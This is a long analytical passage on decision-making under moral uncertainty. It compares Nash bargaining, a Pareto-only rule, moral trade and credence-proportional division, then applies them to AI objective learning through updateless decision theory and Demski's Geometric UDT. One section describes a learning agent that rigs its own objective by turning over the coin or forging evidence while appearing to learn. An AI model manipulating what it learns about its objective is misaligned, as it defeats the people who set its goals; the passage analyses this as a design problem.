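Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use an example to show how the solution favours compromise. Three options score (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) on two theories, and the disagreement point is (0, 0). If the agent's credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7, the solution is the middle option, and no lottery does better.

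If the agent moves 1% of the probability from the middle option to the first theory's favourite, the first theory's score rises by 0.003 and the second's falls by 0.007. Both theories start with a gain of 0.7, so with a credence of p in the first theory, the move increases the product only if 0.3p > 0.7(1 − p), that is, if p > 0.7. At equal credences, MEC also chooses the middle option, but only if one unit on the second theory's scale is worth between 3/7 and 7/3 of a unit on the first's.

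### The effect of the disagreement point

The Nash solution doesn't depend on an exchange rate, but it does depend on the disagreement point, and a party that would lose less if the talks failed can get more. Suppose the agent with the three options has equal credence in the two theories, and the second theory's score at the disagreement point rises from 0 to 0.6. The solution is then a lottery with a 2/3 chance of the middle option and a 1/3 chance of the second theory's favourite, with scores of about 0.47 and 0.8.

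The four baselines considered earlier lead the trustee to three different results.

| Disagreement point | Its scores (Ann, Ben) | Nash solution (Ann, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | (2, 2) | (6.2, 4.8) |
| Doing nothing | (0, 2) | (5.4, 5.6) |
| Worst for each | (1, 1) | (6.4, 4.6) |
| Random draw | (6.4, 4.6) | (6.4, 4.6) |

If doing nothing lets the lease lapse, Ann has more to lose from a failure to agree, so Ben ends up with the higher expected score even though the trustee still thinks Ann's wishes are more likely to be the binding ones. The last two rows have the same solution because of a general result that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove. When two theories disagree about which of two options is better and lotteries between the options are allowed, bargaining from each theory's worst score leads exactly to the random draw.

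A bad enough disagreement point can outweigh almost any credence. Suppose the trustee is 99% sure that Ann's wishes bind her, but a failure to agree would lower Ann's score to −890 and leave Ben's at 1. The Nash solution is then D, Ben's favourite. When two real people bargain, a weak position like Ann's may be a fact about their situation, but two theories have no such position until the agent assigns them one.

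### Decisions taken singly or together

The result of bargaining also depends on whether the agent considers its decisions one at a time or all at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. In their example, Jenny must choose between killing one person and letting two die. She also has a million dollars to give, either to homeless people or to work that reduces the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one, which score the four combinations as follows.

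| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to extinction work | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Give to homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

The theories disagree about both choices. If they bargain over each choice separately, with each theory's worst score as the disagreement point, Jenny tosses a fair coin both times. All four combinations are then equally likely, so her expected score is 0 on both theories. If the theories bargain over both choices together, each concedes the choice where its scores differ less. Jenny then lets the two die and gives to extinction work, which scores 9 on both theories.

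MEC gives the same answer either way, as long as the theories treat the two choices as independent. At a one-to-one exchange rate between the theories' points, letting the two die gains 19 points on the common-sense theory and loses 1 on the utilitarian one, wherever the money goes.

The Pareto-only rule has the same problem as bargaining. Suppose the trustee is at S and can make two changes whose effects add up.

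| Change | Effect on Ann's score | Effect on Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| Let the mill to a tenant | +5 | −1 |
| Restore the chapel | −2 | +4 |
| Do both | +3 | +3 |

Each change on its own is a loss by either Ann's wishes or Ben's, so the rule forbids it. Together the changes are a Pareto improvement from (2, 2) to (5, 5). Nash bargaining from S gives the same results, since the trustee makes neither change when she considers them separately and both when she considers them together.

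Separate votes under proportional chances are no better. The mill proposal would have a 60% chance of passing and the chapel proposal 40%. Ann's expected gain would be 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2 and Ben's would be 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1, which are less than the 3 points each would get if both proposals passed.

Majority votes on separate questions can produce a cycle. Suppose an agent divides its credence equally between three theories. The first ranks x above y above z, the second y above z above x, and the third z above x above y. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer x to y, two thirds y to z, and two thirds z to x. Newberry and Ord regard this as a major theoretical defect of the parliament. The Pareto-only rule avoids the cycle by forbidding the switches from y to x, from z to y, and from x to z, since each is worse according to one of the theories.

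The agent could avoid all these problems by holding a single vote on everything it will ever do, but, as Newberry and Ord point out, nobody could work out the result. They recommend using common sense to choose which decisions to put to the parliament.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) proposes a more definite answer. An agent's options are the plans it can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on a combination of two choices, so she should treat them as one decision, but no one can decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life. This makes the size of a decision less arbitrary, but it also means that two agents with the same credences and opportunities may have to act differently because one can hold more complicated plans in mind. That is easier to accept in a theory of what an agent should decide than in a theory of what it owes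 to Ann and Ben.

### Moral trade

*Moral trade*, in Ord's sense, happens when people with different moral views each do something for the sake of the other's view, and both think the result is better than if they had acted alone. In the trustee's case, Ann's side accepts the cost of the chapel in exchange for the rent from the mill. A single agent can make the same kind of trade between the theories it takes seriously.

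In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is giving away her savings. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory on which it is good to create happy people and an anti-natalist theory on which it is wrong to create anyone. The first favours a charity that helps people have children, and the second favours one that provides contraception. Both theories also see some value in bed nets that protect children from malaria. If f, c and m are the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, the scores are

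10f − 10c + 3m on the utilitarian theory, and −10f + 10c + 3m on the anti-natalist one.

If each theory spends half the money on its favourite charity, the two donations cancel out and both scores are 0. If Jane gives everything to the malaria charity, both scores are 3. But each theory does better by spending its half on its favourite charity, whatever the other half goes to, so Jane can reach the better result only if the theories make a deal.

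Plant notes that a theory with most of the resources may prefer to act alone. If Jane had 90% credence in the utilitarian theory, it would score 8 by spending its share on fertility, even after the anti-natalist 10% cancelled part of the effect. That is much better than the 3 it would score if all the money went to malaria. But the two theories could still agree to stop cancelling each other out by each moving a tenth of Jane's money to malaria, leaving 80% for fertility. The utilitarian score would rise from 8 to 8.6 and the anti-natalist score from −8 to −7.4.

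Trade is in one way easier within a single agent than between people, because the agent carries out both sides of the deal. If the mill came first and the chapel several years later, Ann and Ben would each have to trust the other, or a court. But an agent may change its mind about the theories between the two halves of a deal. It then has to decide whether it is still obliged to carry out the second half, which was meant to make up for a loss, by one theory's standards, in the first.

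### Dividing resources by credence

When the agent's resources are divisible, it can give each theory a share to spend. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* treats theories as owners who may trade with each other, and Kaczmarek and colleagues develop a similar view called Moral Marketplace Theory. Suppose a banker has 60% credence in a theory that favours giving to global health and 40% in one that favours helping future generations by fighting climate change. Under both approaches, the banker should give 60% of the money to health charities and 40% to climate charities.

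MEC would usually recommend giving everything to one cause. Suppose each theory values a dollar for its own cause at five times a dollar for the other. If h% of the money goes to health, the expected choiceworthiness at a rate of one for one is

0.6 × (100 + 4h) + 0.4 × (500 − 4h) = 260 + 0.8h,

so the banker should give all of it to health. The same would be true with only 51% credence in the health theory.

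Nash bargaining doesn't always produce a proportional split either. Lloyd considers a risk-averse health theory that scores a share of h% of the money at √(h/100). On this theory, a guaranteed 36% of the money is as good as a 60% chance of all of it, because √0.36 = 0.6. If the climate theory is risk-neutral and the disagreement point is the random draw, the Nash solution gives health only about half of the money. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share.

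In the marketplace, the disagreement point is the proportional division, so this doesn't happen. The division changes only through deals that benefit both theories. The marketplace is therefore a version of the Pareto-only rule in which credences set the baseline. If someone already gives everything to health charities, the Pareto-only rule with the status quo as its baseline forbids any shift towards climate charities, whereas the marketplace calls for moving 40% of their donations there.

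Proportional division also gives an intermediate result for Singer's argument about giving to the very poor. The Pareto-only rule permits a person with 10% credence in Singer's view to keep everything, while MEC may require her to give nearly all her spare money. Plant points out that if she divides her money among the theories in proportion to her credence in each, she gives away roughly a tenth.

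Theories can also trade over time. In one of Lloyd's examples, an agent with equal credence in two theories has 100 units to spend now, on D or E, and will have another 100 later, for E or F. (D here is a good, not one of the trustee's options.) A unit of D is worth 10 on the first theory and 1 on the second, a unit of F is worth 1 and 10, and a unit of E is worth 2 on both. If each theory controls half of each budget, and each half goes to the good that theory ranks higher at the time, the total is worth 750 on both theories. If the first theory controls all of the first budget and the second theory all of the second, the agent buys only D and then only F, and the total is worth 1,100 on both.

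Lloyd thinks the agent should recalculate such deals if its credences change, so that it isn't governed by "the dead hand of her past credences". If the agent loses most of its confidence in the second theory before the second budget arrives, that theory gets little in return for what it gave up. This harms no one when the parties are theories, but it would look like breaking a promise if they were Ann and Ben.

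Lloyd says the same about new evidence, which creates a problem when a deal works like insurance. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a second budget of 100 units will arrive, and what the second theory would buy with its half is very bad according to the first. The first theory gives up its share of the present budget. In return, 75 of the 100 units will go to the purchase it prefers if the new money comes. If it arrives, Lloyd would have the agent recalculate as if it had known this from the start, and the 75 units become 55. The first theory then loses some of the protection for which it gave up its share.

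### When the resources cannot be divided

If the agent cannot divide its resources, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals the agent's credence in it. The theories can make deals before the draw. In their example, a flood threatens ten giraffes in one mine shaft and twenty canaries in another. The agent has equal credence in a theory on which every animal counts the same and one on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

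| Action | All animals equal | Canaries count a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the resources literally, with half the bricks on each shaft, would kill every animal. Dividing lottery tickets instead gives expected scores of 15 and 7.5 on the two theories. Blocking neither shaft saves some of the animals in both and scores 16 and 8, so it is better than the lottery on both theories.

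Sometimes no deal is available. Suppose the agent has 10% credence in a theory on which it should push George in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and 90% in one that forbids it. Under the lottery, George has a 10% chance of dying. The authors disagree about whether this is acceptable, so they offer a second version, in which the agent takes whichever option the lottery would be most likely to select, and George is safe. But in this version, as with Newberry and Ord's final vote, a theory with a low credence has no influence unless it can make a deal.

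Splitting the trustee's fund is also a doubtful solution. If only one of Ann and Ben has a right to the money, a 60–40 split certainly gives some of it to the wrong person. The split can still be a fair settlement if both accept it, but a trustee who imposes it knows she is violating someone's right to part of the fund.

### How Greaves and Cotton-Barratt judge bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) tentatively concluded that Nash bargaining is inferior to at least one version of MEC, in which the agent sets exchange rates between theories by equalizing the spread of their scores. One reason was the problem of small worlds. The Pareto-only rule has the same problem, as the mill and the chapel show, so this is not a reason to prefer the rule to bargaining.

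Their other reason is that bargaining may not produce the kind of caution that people want when they split a budget. James is unsure how to compare relieving poverty with preventing animal suffering, and wants to split his charitable budget. If each theory's score rises in proportion to the money its cause receives, Nash bargaining with each theory's worst score as the disagreement point supports a split that matches his credences. But it equally supports tossing a coin, weighted by his credences, to decide which cause gets the whole budget, because the expected scores are the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like splitting would be just as happy to toss the coin.

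The same complaint applies to the trustee's solution of (6.2, 4.8), because it is a lottery that leaves either Ann or Ben with a score of 1. A trustee who wanted to protect both from that result would have to exclude such lotteries and choose A.

In the version published in 2024, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt no longer favour MEC and treat the question as open. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that their second version avoids randomizing and that their account of an agent's options deals with small worlds. Someone who finds fanaticism intolerable has a further reason to prefer bargaining, since multiplying all of a theory's scores by a million doesn't give it more influence.

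### The advantage of wanting to harm others

A theory or person can also gain influence by having a favourite option that is terrible for everyone else. Suppose the trustee has a fifth option, V, which scores −50 by Ann's wishes and 10.5 by Ben's, only slightly more than D. If Ben's side won the random draw, it would now choose V, so the expected scores without a deal are 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −14 for Ann and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10.5 = 4.8 for Ben. Ann's delegates would accept almost anything to avoid this, and the Nash solution is D, with scores of (1, 10). Without V, bargaining from the draw gave (6.4, 4.6), so adding V raises Ben's score by 5.4 points even though the trustee never uses it.

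If the disagreement point is the worst score for each, adding V has the same effect. If it is the status quo, the solution is still (6.2, 4.8), because adding V doesn't change the disagreement point.

Bill's threat to make everyone suffer, in Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, works in the same way. Cederborg uses it as an objection to the parliamentary version of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for a powerful AI.

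In a note added to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts the objection and gives an example. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. Suppose also that the other 99% all want the best future, which they score at 1, with hell at −100 and nothing at all at 0. For them, a random draw has an expected score of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would rather get nothing, so they would hand the entire future to the 1% in exchange for not being harmed. Yudkowsky concludes that this is more than enough reason not to use a random draw as the starting point for bargaining.

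The 1% get this advantage from what they really want, without having to bluff. But the same advantage would reward anyone who came to want such things, or who could convince the delegates that they did. A status quo baseline removes this reward, but with billions of people it may leave the delegates with nothing they are allowed to agree on, as Cederborg argues. Majority rule also removes it, but leaves minorities unprotected.

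The problem is less serious between moral theories, since few people find a theory plausible if its aim is to frustrate another one. A theory's aim also can't be changed to improve its bargaining position. If an agent finds that a theory is gaining influence through the harm it would do, the agent can change the disagreement point or the list without wronging anybody, whereas removing a person from the list takes away that person's protection.

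The problem can still arise without hostility. The health minister's second theory, on which microbes matter, would allow 10,000 people to die to protect microbes. If the minister's two theories bargained with a random draw as the fallback, the second would have a 0.1% chance of being selected in the draw, and the first would give up something to remove that chance. The more people the second theory would allow to die, the more the first would have to offer.

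## Whether learning is itself a Pareto improvement

The Pareto-only rule uses credences only to decide which objectives go on the list, so learning changes what the agent may do mainly by removing objectives from it. If a court rules that the deed binds the trustee to Ann's wishes, the trustee can remove Ben's and move from S to C, which Ben's veto had prevented. Since the rule protects every listed objective from loss, the question is whether it would have let the trustee adopt a policy of obeying the court before the ruling.

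### Choosing a policy before the evidence arrives

Under most decision theories, an agent updates its credences on what it observes and then chooses the best act. An agent following *updateless decision theory* (UDT) instead chooses a whole policy using its *prior*, the credences it started with, and does not revise that policy later. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* credits the idea to Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov.

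The two approaches differ in a case called counterfactual mugging. Someone who can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On tails, he asks the agent for $100. On heads, he pays it $10,000, but only if he predicts it would have paid on tails. An agent that has seen tails and updated has nothing to gain by paying. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays.

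An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, because its policy can make later acts depend on what it sees. A comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes learning as reacting to news as one's past self would have wanted. "Find out which objective is right, then follow it" is therefore a policy whose scores we can compare with those of other policies.

### Puppies and rainbows

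Demski makes this comparison in *Geometric UDT*, using the machine that serves humanity, which wants either puppies or rainbows. The two are equally likely, and the machine can find out which within three seconds of being switched on. A universe full of rainbows scores 100 if humanity wants rainbows, but a universe full of puppies scores only 90 if humanity wants puppies, because puppies are harder to make.

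The result depends on whether each objective counts only what happens in the world where it is the right one, or also what the machine would have done in the other world. Each pair in the table lists the score for puppies first and the score for rainbows second.

| Policy | Own world only | Expected value | Both worlds equally | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | (90, 0) | 45 | (180, 0) | 90 |
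| Always make rainbows | (0, 100) | 50 | (0, 200) | 100 |
| Learn, then make what humanity wants | (90, 100) | 95 | (90, 100) | 95 |
| Learn, then make the other thing | (0, 0) | 0 | (90, 100) | 95 |

If each objective counts only its own world, learning is a Pareto improvement on both fixed policies and has the highest expected value. The Pareto-only rule and UDT both let the machine learn.

Demski calls objectives that depend on what happens in both worlds "nosy neighbors". For example, people in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world and care about the puppies in it. Another example involves the Game of Life, a mathematical grid that evolves by fixed rules. Someone who cares about certain patterns in it, wherever they occur in the abstract, also has nosy-neighbor values.

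When both objectives count both worlds equally, an updateless agent with even odds always makes rainbows, even if everyone it meets asks for puppies, because this has an expected value of 100, compared with 95 for learning. A Pareto-only agent whose baseline is always making rainbows cannot start learning, since the rainbow objective would lose 100 points. If its baseline is learning, it cannot switch to always making rainbows, since the puppy objective would lose 90.

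No other baseline helps. Write P and R for the two scores. Any policy that fills both universes with puppies, rainbows or a mixture satisfies

P/90 + R/100 = 2,

so P can rise only if R falls. Every policy is therefore Pareto-efficient, and the agent has to keep whichever one it started with.

With some baselines, the Pareto-only rule forbids learning if the objectives are even slightly nosy. Suppose the baseline is always making rainbows, and each objective gives the other world a fraction k of the weight it gives its own. The baseline then scores (0, 100 + 100k) for puppies and rainbows, and learning scores (90, 100). Learning has the higher expected value whenever k is below 0.9, but the Pareto-only rule forbids it for any k above zero. With k at 0.01, the rule forgoes a 90-point gain for puppies to avoid a one-point loss for rainbows.

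The rule is much more favourable to learning if the baseline is a fair coin toss between the two fixed policies. The toss scores (45 + 45k, 50 + 50k), so learning is a Pareto improvement on it for any k below 1. At k = 1, learning and the toss have the same scores.

### Evidence that can mislead

The machine in Demski's example never makes a mistake about what humanity wants. Suppose instead that it identifies the right objective with probability q, and that each objective is scored only in the world where it is the right one. Learning then scores (90q, 100q). If q is 99%, learning scores (89.1, 99), while always making rainbows scores (0, 100). The rule forbids learning because of the one-point loss on the second objective, although learning has the higher expected value for any q above about 53%. Compared with the coin toss, learning scores higher on both objectives whenever q is above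 one half.

In statistics, Cheng (2026) applies a similar standard in *Improving Robust Decisions with Data*. The paper studies a decision-maker who knows only that the process generating the data belongs to some set, and who starts with the decision that is best in the worst case. Cheng asks when data can raise the expected payoff under the true process, whichever it is, and finds that common methods such as maximum likelihood may fail to do this. An agent that learns by such a method can therefore do worse than its cautious starting point under some processes in the set.

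The distinction between counting one world and counting both also matters for people. Ann has uses for the money whether or not the deed entitles her to it. Suppose a bribe has left the fund at C, with scores of (10, 1), and a court could now settle what the deed means. If we score each person's wishes only in the case where they are binding, obeying the court gives (10, 10), a Pareto improvement. But if we count what each person wants under either ruling, and the court is 60% likely to side with Ann, her expected score falls from 10 to 6.4 while Ben's rises from 1 to 4.6, so Ann could veto the hearing.

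The first way of scoring fits the trustee's duty better, because her duty is to follow whichever wishes bind her. It would be strange if someone with no right to the fund could stop her from finding out whose wishes those are. A defender of the rule who accepts this must give up part of the protection it offered Ann as a person, since Ann may well lose money as a result of the hearing.

Learning can also go wrong when the agent influences the evidence. *Learning and manipulating learning*, an essay introducing a 2020 paper on machines that learn their objectives, gives the example of an agent that will follow one objective if a coin lying on a rock shows heads and another if it shows tails. The agent has an even chance of either objective if it only looks at the coin, but if it can turn the coin over, it can choose its own objective while appearing to learn it. The essay calls a learning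 process *unriggable* if the agent's actions cannot change the credences it expects, on average, to end up with.

The paper proves that for any riggable process, the objectives can be relabelled so that the agent's best policy is certain to lose value on every objective. Suppose, for example, that the trustee's grade is her score by whichever wishes the court upholds. After an honest hearing, the court would uphold Ann's wishes, and the trustee would score 5 by Ann's wishes and 9 by Ben's, so her grade would be 5. If she forged a page of the deed, the court would uphold Ben's wishes, and the scores would fall to 4 and 8, but her grade would rise to 8. A trustee who maximized her grade would therefore commit the forgery, whereas the Pareto-only rule forbids it because it lowers both scores.

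### Geometric UDT

Demski wants a machine that keeps the advantages of choosing a policy in advance but can't completely ignore the right objective. Geometric UDT uses what an updating agent would do as its baseline and chooses the Nash bargaining solution relative to it, with or without credence weights. Either way, the expected value for each objective should be at least as high as if humanity had built a machine that updates.

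In the nosy version of the example, the baseline is (90, 100). This is already on the Pareto frontier, so no Pareto improvement is available and the machine learns. Demski points out that a Pareto-efficient policy always maximizes expected value on *some* prior. Here, that prior gives puppies 10/19 and rainbows 9/19, and all the policies on the frontier tie at about 94.7. The machine therefore chooses learning because of the baseline, since the prior alone doesn't favor it over the other policies on the frontier.

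Both objectives can score higher than they would under learning when each world is better suited to making what the other objective favours. Suppose the machine could make 90 points' worth of puppies or 300 of rainbows in the puppy world, and 100 of rainbows or 270 of puppies in the rainbow world. Learning still gives (90, 100). If both objectives give both worlds equal weight, making rainbows in the puppy world and puppies in the rainbow world gives (270, 300), and Geometric UDT recommends doing so.

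A humanity that wanted puppies would then live in a universe full of rainbows. All 270 of its points would come from what the machine would have done in a world that isn't real. The trade is good only if humanity values that other world so highly. If humanity gives it only a fraction k of that weight, the trade scores (270k, 300k), which is worse than learning when k is below one third. A machine that was unsure about k could add, as separate objectives, versions of both that count only what happens in humanity's own world. The Pareto-only rule would then exclude the trade, because it scores worse than learning on those versions.

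Because the nosy puppy and rainbow objectives are exact opposites, they also keep the product of gains at zero, however much a third objective might gain. A reader of the essay noticed another flaw in the product, that two losses multiply to a positive number. A machine that made nothing would score (0, 0), with "gains" of −90 and −100 and a product of 9,000. Considering only policies that are no worse than the baseline on any objective fixes this.

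### Stated odds or unknown true values

A reader commenting on *Geometric UDT* objected that always making rainbows is the right answer in the nosy case. If neither objective depends on which world is real, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make.

Demski agreed, but only if the even odds describe what humanity actually prefers. If they describe its uncertainty about its true values, it would be best to satisfy those values, whatever they are. The reader answered that nosiness seems to remove this distinction, since either set of true values would still cover both worlds. Demski then compared the two positions to a dispute in statistics. The reader wanted to maximize expected value by the stated odds, while Demski wanted a guarantee that would hold for the unknown true values.

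Demski's guarantee holds, but only relative to the updating policy. Compared with always making rainbows, learning is better if humanity wants puppies (90 against 0) and worse if it wants rainbows (100 against 200). Learning guarantees half of the highest possible score on either objective, whereas always making rainbows has an even chance of scoring nothing.

The case for rainbows also depends on the exchange rate. If a puppy point counted for twice as much, always making puppies would score highest, with 180. Someone who trusts the exchange rate has no obvious reason to give up five points of expected value for a guaranteed minimum. There is a better reason to learn if they doubt the rate, but that reason can't come from the rule alone.

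Another reader proposed telling the machine to match its acts to the values it observes locally, which rules out nosy objectives. This makes learning safe, but Demski thinks human values may well be nosy, and if they are, the design would exclude the right objective. A third possibility from the discussion is that people want to follow a good process for finding out what they value and don't want anyone to maximize according to their present odds. Always making rainbows would then go against what they want, even if the odds were accurate.

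### Revising the prior

An updateless agent never corrects a bad prior. In an earlier essay, *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski imagines an agent whose prior gives a 50% chance of being in a world of lizards who reward policies that update. If the lizards' reward were large enough, an updateless agent with this prior would refuse to pay the mugger on Earth, however much evidence it had that it was on Earth. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, and a broad prior will contain many such worlds.

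Demski suggests that bargaining could limit how much an agent sacrifices in one possibility to gain in another. Suppose the mugger will make the same offer five times, all decided by a single coin toss, and the agent has $500. An updateless agent that values each dollar equally pays all five times and ends up with $50,500 on heads and nothing on tails. An agent that maximizes the product of its final wealth on heads and on tails pays only twice, since $20,500 × $300 is slightly more than $30,500 × $200. But this calculation uses having no money as the disagreement point. If the disagreement point is refusing every time, paying even once is a loss on tails, so the Pareto-only rule forbids it.

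In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider an agent that discovers a possibility it had never thought of. It can't update on this in the usual way, because its prior gave the possibility no probability. A *closed-minded* agent ignores the discovery and keeps its policy. An *open-minded* agent works out what prior it should have had from the start and adopts the policy that would have been best under that prior, as far as its past acts allow.

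Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. One driver has committed to daring, expecting any opponent to predict this and swerve. She scores 0 if the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves when he dares, and −10 if they crash. Then he dares, and it occurs to her for the first time that some opponents are reckless and dare no matter what. If she decides she should have given this probability p, daring is worth −10p by her revised prior, so she swerves if p is above 10%. An ordinary opponent who foresees this will dare just to make her think of reckless opponents. A closed-minded driver can't be exploited like this, but she crashes into every reckless opponent. Macé and colleagues think the open-minded policy is better despite the exploitation.

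They leave open whether agents should also be open-minded about values. Under the Pareto-only rule, each newly discovered objective would add a veto, so anyone could block a change by coming up with a plausible theory at the right moment. Refusing to consider new theories would prevent this but might exclude the correct one.

### Parties with different beliefs

The candidate objectives may also come with different predictions about what the agent will see. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, and Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, study an agent that acts for two parties who disagree about the facts. They prove that a policy is Pareto-efficient, with each party judging it by their own beliefs, exactly when for some starting weights w₁ and w₂ the agent always maximizes

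w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂.

Here Pᵢ is the probability that party i's prior gave to the agent's observations so far, given its actions, and Eᵢ is the utility party i now expects under their own beliefs. The agent therefore shifts weight towards the party that predicted its observations better. If both parties have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and the relative weights never change, which gives Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

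In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each scores 30 for a whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If they agree to split the cake, each scores 20. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects to score 0.9 × 30 = 27.

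Suppose the robot starts with equal weights and sees a red cake. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake is now worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it is worth 20, and giving it to Bob is worth 3, so Alice gets it all. No fixed weights would give both Alice and Bob an expected value of 27, because the robot would then treat a cake of either colour the same way. It would give Alice the whole cake if her weight were above two thirds, give it to Bob if her weight were below one third, and split it in between.

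If the baseline is splitting the cake, the Pareto-only rule permits this arrangement as long as the robot judges the plan as a whole. Once Bob has seen a red cake, he would rather go back to the split.

But the agreement is spurious in Mongin's sense. Whatever the true probability of red, Alice and Bob's expected scores add up to 30, while the split would give them a total of 40. Pivato and Tchouante would not count this agreement, because their Pareto condition applies only where everyone nearly agrees about the probabilities. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. That rules out some cases in which one has information the other lacks, but at least one of them is still wrong about the probability.

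The shift can also become extreme. If Alice and Bob disagreed in the same way about each of five cakes, with both treating the cakes' colours as independent, and all five were red, Alice's weight would be 9⁵, or 59,049, times Bob's, and Bob would lose almost all his influence over the robot because he was wrong about colours.

Critch also describes a reading on which one unknown fact determines both how the world works and which utility function is correct. Shifting weight is then the same as learning which objective is right, which explains the two versions of the puppies example. If each objective counts only its own world, the probability that people ask for puppies is 1 under the puppy objective and 0 under the rainbow objective, so a request for puppies moves all the weight to the puppy objective. If both objectives count both worlds equally, the formula has to treat the two observations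 as equally important to each, so the weights never move and the machine always makes rainbows. In between, the rainbow objective keeps a fraction k of its weight in the puppy world, and the machine makes puppies when 90 is greater than 100k. This gives the same threshold as before, k below 0.9.

### Refining values

An agent can also learn more about what an objective requires without learning whether that objective is the right one. London and Mohseni call this *value refinement*, and describe an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. At first, each thinks one can gain only if the other loses. On reflection, the arborist realizes she wants the seeds and the baker realizes he wants the rind, so both can have what they want.

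For a single agent, refining an option she already ranks first provably has positive expected value if it takes no resources. Suppose she values an option at 5, and on reflection finds that it has two equally likely versions, worth 8 and 2. She can now choose the version worth 8 instead of accepting the average of 5. The proof assumes that her present valuation equals the average of what she expects to think later, and that she isn't certain the versions will turn out to be equally good. When each round of reflection takes resources and the gains diminish, she should continue as long as the next round's expected gain is at least the value of the resources it takes.

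They also state a theorem about bargaining in which two parties are dividing a single resource by the Nash solution, then learn on reflection that it has two parts they can divide separately. By the theorem, if there is some chance that the parties weight the two parts differently, both have a higher expected payoff after this refinement than before.

The proof has a gap because it assumes that neither party can lose when new options become available. A new option can reduce one party's gain even though it can't reduce the highest available product of gains. With Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's three options, (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and equal credences, the Nash solution is (0.7, 0.7), with a product of 0.49. If someone discovers a fourth option, (1, 0.65), it becomes the solution because its product is 0.65, and the second party's score falls from 0.7 to 0.65.

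The conclusion is safer in simple cases like the orange. Suppose each party scores 1 for the whole resource, scores rise in proportion to the amount of each part received, and failure to agree leaves both with 0. Then neither party can end up with less than one half. If one party's score were below one half, a small step towards giving it everything would raise its score by a larger percentage than it lowered the other's, so the product of their scores would rise. Splitting the undivided resource equally gives each party exactly one half, so refinement can't make either of them worse off.

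For an agent that follows the Pareto-only rule, refining has an advantage over learning which objective is right, because it doesn't rule out any objective. The agent can keep its baseline and test each new option against it, which avoids the problem with the Nash solution. London and Mohseni show that refinement has some chance of revealing an option that is best on two conflicting values, provided the agent's uncertainty allows for one. Suppose the machine discovered that puppies need only the land and rainbows only the sky. It could then fill both universes with puppies and rainbows, which would score (180, 200) on the nosy objectives. This is a Pareto improvement on every earlier policy, including always making rainbows, and the machine could adopt it without finding out which of the two humanity wants.
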